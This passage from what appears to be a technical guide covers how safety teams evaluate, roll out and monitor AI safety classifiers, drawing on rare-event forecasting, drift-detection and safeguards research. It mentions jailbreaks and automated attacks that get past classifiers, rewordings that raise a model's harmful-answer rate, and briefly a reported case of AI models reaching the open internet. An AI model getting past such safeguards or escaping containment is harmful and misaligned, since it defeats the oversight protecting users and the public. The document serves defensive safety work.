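RotaShield shows that a clean trial is weak evidence about rare harm, but a safety team shouldn't expect later surveillance to work as well as it did for vaccines. CDC attributes its success with RotaShield to the illness being unusual, appearing soon after vaccination, and occurring about once per 10,000 doses. It contrasts this with paralysis from the oral polio vaccine, which occurred about once per million doses, and with disorders that develop slowly. Doctors also knew which infants had received RotaShield, whereas the victim of a fraud planned with a chatbot may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

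The larger difference is that attackers can look for weaknesses in a classifier, while a vaccine's risk doesn't change in response to the trial. Because that risk is stable, each dose without a reaction is evidence about the next one. The rule of three depends on this stability.

Suppose the new classifier handled all traffic on the example service for 100 days without a serious miss. The rule would put the rate below one in 330 million. If someone then found a bypass and used it ten times a day, the rate would be one in a million, more than 300 times that limit. The earlier calculation would still be correct, but it would apply only to the period before attackers knew about the bypass.

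### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed mostly at Anthropic, for predicting rare failures from more frequent ones instead of waiting for them to occur. The method relies on the fact that a language model can answer the same request differently each time. A request that the model refuses on every attempt in a test may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this chance the elicitation probability. Most of the risk usually comes from the few requests where it is highest.

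The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each request in a test set.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of how rare such a score is.
4. Extend the line to predict the highest score among a much larger number of requests.

In an invented example, the most dangerous request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and if the scores follow a straight line, it halves again each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The forecast is then 10⁻² for 10,000 requests and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. A team that had seen no harmful answers in its test would therefore expect that, among 100,000 requests, at least one would produce a harmful answer about one time in ten that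 it was sent. However, the forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the second had been 10⁻⁵, the forecast for 10,000 requests would be 13 times lower.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average factor of at least 3,000. Forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, so they tended to overestimate the risk, which is safer than underestimating it.

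The method assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt. They tested forecasts across at most a factor of 1,000, while going from a two-week 1% canary to a year of full traffic on the example service is a factor of 2,600. They also mostly measured the chance of one fixed harmful answer, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer takes many samples.

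In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of a harmful answer by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it, so the estimate still applies to the original. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. They could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

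Their results also show why the choice of requests matters. They had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the most successful rewording raised the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A trial that happened to contain only the original wording would make Phi-4 look almost perfectly safe.

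Angell and colleagues accurately predicted the worst case among unseen requests, but their test was easier than real use. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions into two halves, so nearly every question had versions in both. Attackers would use questions and disguises that the team had not seen in any form.

Several other methods try to reach rare failures with fewer samples:

- **Looking where failures cluster.** *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) learns which inputs tend to cause failures, samples more of them and corrects for the imbalance. It estimates error rates of 0.1% to 0.01% with a standard error of about 1% of the rate. A harm at one in 10 million is at least 1,000 times rarer.
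- **Climbing in steps.** Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the chance of a mildly bad answer, then of a worse one among similar prompts, and multiply. Seven steps of one in ten reach one in 10 million. But if each step's estimate is 20% too low, the final figure is only about a fifth of the true one. They measured excessively long and repetitive answers, on prompts built from another model's vocabulary, and say that their results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.
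- **Assuming a share of attackers.** In *SCARCE*, Wang and colleagues also climb in steps, and estimate how often jailbreaks succeed in a population where a chosen fraction of users is hostile. Their average error was 2.6% when that fraction was at least one in 1,000, although the reference figures were themselves uncertain by about 28%. The method worked on a second style of attack after they recalibrated it with labelled examples.

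The team has to supply the distribution of requests in every case. In *SCARCE*, for example, if ordinary users almost never cause a violation, doubling the assumed share of attackers roughly doubles the estimated violation rate. A staged rollout can't show how many attackers will arrive after release or what they will try.

The methods are more useful for comparing classifiers. A team could estimate how often harmful answers get past the old and new classifiers on the same requests, and some of the error in the two estimates might cancel. A forecast that serious misses will appear soon after release is a good reason to investigate before going further. A reassuring forecast deserves less weight, because the test set lacks the attacks most likely to prove it wrong.

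### What a canary catches cheaply

A staged rollout is still useful because many faults are frequent enough to appear almost immediately. Suppose a badly set threshold makes the new classifier block 1% of harmless exchanges instead of 0.05%. In its first hour, a 1% canary would block about 42 exchanges instead of two, which is clear evidence of a fault. A full release would block about 4,200 in the same hour.

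Large losses of recall also show up, though more slowly. Over two weeks, a 10% canary on the example service should catch about 126 harmful exchanges. If a fault that appears only in live use halved recall, the count would fall to about 63. Chance would almost never produce a drop that large, so the team would need to look for either a fault or a change in the attacks.

A failure in November 2025 at Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers web traffic, shows what can happen without these steps. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that its bot-detection system used. The file spread to every machine in the network, exceeded a limit in the software and made it fail. A canary on a few machines would probably have exposed the problem within minutes, without any knowledge of rare events.

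Cloudflare has since built Snapstone, which by default releases configuration changes in steps, monitors the network's health and reverses a bad change automatically. Before that, its teams could do this, but it took a lot of work and they didn't do it consistently. A safety team could easily have the same gap if it tests each new classifier in a canary but sends new thresholds straight to all users.

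## Deciding on full release and watching afterwards

By the end of the canary, the team has measured relative recall in the shadow run, recall on known attacks with planted cases, and disruption to users in the canary. None of these results covers harms below the detection limit. The team still has to decide whether to release the new classifier, because keeping the old one also lets harm through.

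### Why not to average the evidence

Combining the three results into one score can hide a serious loss. Suppose the new classifier catches 12.5% more harmful exchanges in the shadow run and halves false blocks in the canary, but its recall on planted requests about biological weapons falls from 95% to 60%, a drop of 37%. The average of +12.5%, +50% and −37% is an improvement of about 9%, so a team that looked only at the average would release a classifier that had lost more than a third of its protection against the worst harm.

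The team should check each source against its own requirement, using the guardrail margins it set before the test, rather than average the sources. Averaging works for repeated measurements of the same quantity with independent errors, but these sources measure different quantities, and much of their error is bias, which more data won't remove. If two sources disagree about the same kind of harm, the team should read the cases to find out why.

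### How likely the new classifier is to be better

In one day of the example service's shadow run, 15 harmful exchanges were caught only by the new classifier and 5 only by the old one. Let θ be the chance that a harmful disagreement favours the new classifier. With a flat prior, which treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand, the probability that θ is above one half equals the chance that 21 fair coin tosses give at most 15 heads:

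1 − (20,349 + 5,985 + 1,330 + 210 + 21 + 1) / 2²¹ ≈ 98.7%

This uses the same 20 labels as McNemar's test, so it isn't extra evidence, but it addresses a more useful question and gives the team an estimate to plan with. The average value of θ is now 16/22, or 73%. At 20 harmful disagreements a day, the new classifier should catch about 9.1 more harmful exchanges a day than the old one, slightly fewer than the 10 in the raw counts.

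The 98.7% probability depends on its assumptions. A sceptic whose prior belief was equivalent to 18 earlier disagreements, split evenly between the two classifiers, would put it at about 95% and expect only five extra catches a day. If the 20 exchanges came from seven attackers, four of them caught only by the new classifier, the flat prior would give just 64%. The calculation also covers only attacks from before the switch, when attackers had no reason to study the new classifier.

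### The cost ratio at which the choice changes

Let k be the team's exchange rate, the number of false blocks it considers as bad as one miss. The new classifier is expected to catch more harm and makes 5,000 fewer false blocks a day, so it is better than the old one at any value of k. If the labels had split 5 to 15 instead, the new classifier would be expected to miss 9.1 more harmful exchanges a day than the old one. The team would then prefer it only if k were below 5,000 ÷ 9.1 ≈ 550.

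The harder choice is whether to use the new classifier alone or keep both and block any exchange that either one flags. The table shows the net gain over the old classifier, measured in false blocks avoided.

| Choice | Expected extra catches a day | False blocks a day | Net gain at k = 1,000 | Net gain at k = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier alone | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| New classifier alone | 9.1 | 5,000 | 14,100 | 23,200 |
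| Block on either flag | 14.5 | 12,000 | 12,500 | 27,100 |

The two best choices are equal when

14.5k − 2,000 = 9.1k + 5,000

k ≈ 1,300

The new classifier alone is better if k is below 1,300, but above that, the extra protection from keeping both classifiers justifies 7,000 more false blocks a day. A team may be able to agree on whether k is above or below 1,300 even if it can't agree on an exact value.

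These totals count all misses equally. Suppose one of the five exchanges that only the old classifier caught was a serious request for help with a biological weapon, and none of the new classifier's 15 was. At k = 1,000, the new classifier's other advantages are equivalent to avoiding 16 ordinary misses, 11 from its net gain in ordinary catches and 5 from its 5,000 fewer false blocks. If the team considers the weapons miss more than 16 times as bad as an ordinary one, the total favours the old classifier. On a severity scale where each level is five times as serious as the one below, a difference of two levels would be enough, because it would make the weapons miss 25 times as bad.

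One such exchange is very weak evidence about the whole category. With a flat prior, there is still a 25% chance that the new classifier is better on biological weapons. But the team doesn't need to know which classifier is better to see that removing the old one from this category is too risky.

### Release, keep both, split or wait

Releasing the new classifier everywhere makes sense if it passes every guardrail and no severe category looks worse. Full release is the cheapest option to run, and it gives users the full reduction in false blocks.

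**Keeping both** suits a team that puts a high value on preventing each miss or has found that the classifiers catch different attacks. It requires the compute for two classifiers, but attackers have to get past both.

**Releasing by category** is usually the best choice when the evidence is mixed. The team could use the new classifier alone for fraud and harassment, and for biological weapons keep blocking anything that either the old or the new classifier flags. Each category then needs its own evidence, and a disguised request may end up in the wrong category. Anthropic's August 2026 biology update made a similar split within a single classifier. It allowed more questions about health and education, but still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model.

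**Extending the test** is worthwhile only if the results could change the decision. On the example service, another week with the old classifier would cause about 64 extra misses and 35,000 extra false blocks. At k = 1,000, the old classifier would be the better choice only if θ were below 37.5%, which has a probability of about 0.04%. It is therefore not worth waiting for more ordinary traffic, though it might be worth waiting for a week of red-teaming on biological weapons. Before deploying significant changes to its classifiers, Anthropic runs a dedicated bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks.

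Sometimes the team should reject all four options and change the design. The exchange classifier did better than its predecessor in red-teaming but needed 50% more compute, so Anthropic built the two-stage cascade to reduce the compute needed.

### Keeping the old classifier running

After release, the old classifier can take the new one's place in shadow. The team keeps labelling a sample of the exchanges where the two disagree. If attackers are adapting, the new classifier's lead of 15 to 5 will shrink.

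After full release, the bias from interrupted answers favors the new classifier instead of the old one, because the new classifier is now cutting answers short. This inflates its measured lead, so a shrinking lead is a stronger warning than it would be without the bias.

The team could also leave a small random group of users on the old classifier. If the group made up 1% of traffic, this would add about three misses and 1,500 false blocks a month. The group would be far too small to compare misses, but it could reveal slow effects on users, such as cancelled subscriptions, that a shadow run can't measure. Keeping the group is defensible if the harms are mild, the old classifier's protection was acceptable until the release, and the group has an end date. For severe harms, everyone should have the best protection available.

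### Planted cases, reports and incident reviews

After release, a fixed set of planted cases checks that the classifier is still running everywhere, and a fresh set drawn from recent attacks checks that it still works. According to its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts to its own platform and to Amazon's and Google's clouds, and checks that all three block the same content.

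At that time, the classifiers had been off on Anthropic's contractor platforms for about nine months. The Next Web reports that the February assessment had not considered those platforms as a source of risk. The test prompts could reveal a fault only on the platforms that received them, so someone has to be responsible for the list of routes and update it whenever the company adds a route.

User reports mostly reveal over-blocking, including effects that flag rates don't measure. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards' interventions. Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively. By September it expected some users to see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

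A company usually has to pay for reports of misses. Anthropic offers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful questions, and says its bounty programme has averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025. A fall in reports could mean that the classifier has improved or that participants have lost interest, so the team should track how many people are still trying.

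When someone finds a serious miss, the team should search its stored traffic for earlier cases, which can be a huge job. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a two-stage search for cases in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and the company still didn't find a January incident until August. A team that deleted its logs after 90 days would no longer have had the transcripts from January.

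### Rollback triggers and their owners

Each trigger needs a named person who can act without calling a meeting, and a deputy. The example service might use these:

| Trigger | Immediate action | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| No flags in five minutes of average traffic | Restore the old classifier automatically | On-call engineer |
| More than 12,000 flags in a day, mostly false | Restore the old classifier | Product lead |
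| In a week's labels, the old classifier's unique catches outnumber the new one's | Block on either flag | Head of safeguards |
| One severe miss that the old classifier would have caught | Block on either flag in that category | Head of safeguards |
| A planted case gets through on any route | Suspend the route until the fault is fixed | On-call engineer |

If the new classifier crashes or causes a surge of false blocks, restoring the old one fixes the problem but lets through the harmful exchanges that only the new one catches. If the new classifier misses harmful exchanges that the old one caught, blocking any exchange that either classifier flags restores the old protection while keeping what the new one added.

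The team shouldn't rely on a quick repair instead. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimated that the company could train a classifier against a new jailbreak in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, although deployment could take days. In one test, such training cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. But in February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that fixing the jailbreaks it had learned of privately took longer than it had hoped.

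### Detecting drift

Drift is a change in traffic that can make an unchanged classifier less accurate. New slang, a new product or a new jailbreak can cause it. Since labels arrive slowly, researchers have tried to detect drift from the classifier's scores alone.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set. It measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic) and raises an alarm if the gap is too large. Across 800 simulated runs with four classifiers and five kinds of change, the monitor correctly detected 86.8% of the changes. In the other runs, it raised an alarm before the change or on an unchanged comparison stream. With the 100-score window, detection took about 40 prompts on average.

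The test was much easier than real monitoring, because the traffic switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a further simulation, the monitor reliably raised an alarm only when at least 20% of the traffic changed. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, needed a change in 4% of the traffic. If harmful traffic on the example service rose tenfold, it would still be 0.01% of exchanges, or 1/400 of the share CUSUM needed.

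Ordinary variety in traffic also triggers alarms. When Leong mixed several kinds of harmless traffic, such as creative writing and code, the first monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating it on a representative sample brought the rate down to 2.6%. An alarm shows only that the scores have changed, so the team still has to label exchanges to find out whether recall has fallen.

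An attack that makes harmful prompts look safe may not change the score distribution noticeably. Running the old classifier in shadow can help detect such an attack, because the two classifiers may disagree on those prompts. Leong took 49 prompts that an automated attack had got past one classifier and compared that classifier's scores with those of a second one that the attack had not targeted. The disagreement was large enough to raise an alarm for 37 of the 49 prompts with one second classifier and for 46 with another. But when the attack targeted two versions of the same classifier together, it got 6 of 13 prompts past both. An attacker who knows that the team still runs the old classifier can try to get past both in the same way.

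A monitor can also fail without an obvious error. Leong set a 16-token limit on three reasoning models, which write hidden reasoning before they answer. None returned a valid safety score in 100 attempts. Software that converts an empty response into a default score could record every exchange as safe, so the team should count missing scores as failures.

### An acceptance standard for repairs

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, go further and test a system that repairs itself after an alarm. Small probes, one for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones, read the classifier's internal state and estimate whether each verdict is wrong under the company's policy. The system reverses verdicts that are probably wrong and raises an alarm if suspected errors show a sustained increase. The team then labels recent exchanges and retrains the probes, leaving the classifier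 unchanged.

The system tests each repair on 300 separate labelled exchanges. It accepts the repair only if recall is no more than five percentage points below its value before the drift and over-blocking is no more than five points above its value before the drift. It gets four attempts, each with up to 300 new labels. In 100 simulated episodes, 79 repairs passed. An episode used a median of 600 labels, a mean of 870 and at most 1,500. With all the available data, 87 passed. The remaining cases would need retraining of the classifier, which takes more resources.

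A written standard and a label budget are good ideas for any team, but these numbers won't apply to rare harms. In a separate detection test, the alarm typically came when the new type of attack made up 11.5% of traffic, which would be over a million exchanges a day on the example service. The labels also came from traffic with the same high share of attacks, while 300 random exchanges from the example service would contain 0.003 harmful ones on average.

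The five-point tolerance is also weaker than it sounds. Sandoval and Topcu report a standard error of three to seven points for each recall measurement, so a repair could easily pass even if its true recall had fallen by more than five points. If recall is about 80%, a non-inferiority test with the same margin would need about 800 harmful cases from before the drift and another 800 from after it.

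Repeated repairs can make the monitor less sensitive, because after each one the system adds the new attack to what it treats as normal traffic. In two of five simulated series of attacks, a later attack raised no alarm. The team should keep a fixed reference from before the first attack, so that harmful traffic doesn't gradually come to count as normal.

### What the decision record should contain

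An outsider can't repeat the labelling or see the traffic, so the decision record has to show how the evidence led to the decision. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report, for example, explains why the company considered its classifiers good enough to deploy a model that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Part of the record | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|
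| Standard | Significant obstacles on the likeliest paths to harm, with stricter interpretations discussed and rejected |
| Threat | People who need dozens of answers over weeks or months |
| Evidence and its limits | Red-teaming of earlier, larger classifiers, with a warning that the deployed ones might be less robust |
| Old system against new | 93.1% and 98.3% of a set of earlier jailbreaks blocked |
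| Forecast | Highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks available on at most one day in five to ten |
| Monitoring | Seven kinds of change to watch for |
| Owner | The Responsible Scaling Officer, who must investigate and correct any important change within 30 days |

The comparison between the two systems is the weakest part. Misses fell from 6.9% to 1.7%, but Anthropic doesn't give the number of jailbreaks or the two systems' false positive rates. The jailbreaks also came from attacks on an early version of the system, which may have favoured its successor.

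The forecast is the most useful part, because events could prove it wrong. Nine months later, Anthropic quoted it and reported that it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since the launch. That is consistent with the forecast, though the company could have missed one. In August 2026, after finding the gap on its contractor platforms, Anthropic raised its February assessment of the risk from very low to low. Outsiders could see the change because both assessments were public.

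Some details would help attackers, so a company may have to redact them. For a pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic gave the redacted text to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. When METR (2026) reviewed part of a later report, it published both its original review and one that reflected Anthropic's planned changes, so readers could see what the criticism had changed. METR also listed the evidence behind its judgement and noted that a key conclusion relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees.

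For the example service, the record should include the decision rule and its date, the number of labels used to calculate each percentage, the value of k and who chose it, and any departures from the plan. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of departures from its safety policy, including lapses as small as finishing an evaluation three days late.

The record should also include disagreements. Anthropic gave one of its models access to internal messages and asked it to review a draft of the August 2026 report. According to The Next Web, the review revealed that senior people had argued both for and against raising the company's estimate of misalignment risk. If the head of safeguards on the example service wanted to keep both classifiers and the product lead wanted to release the new one alone, an outsider should be able to read both arguments and see what evidence would have changed each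 person's mind.
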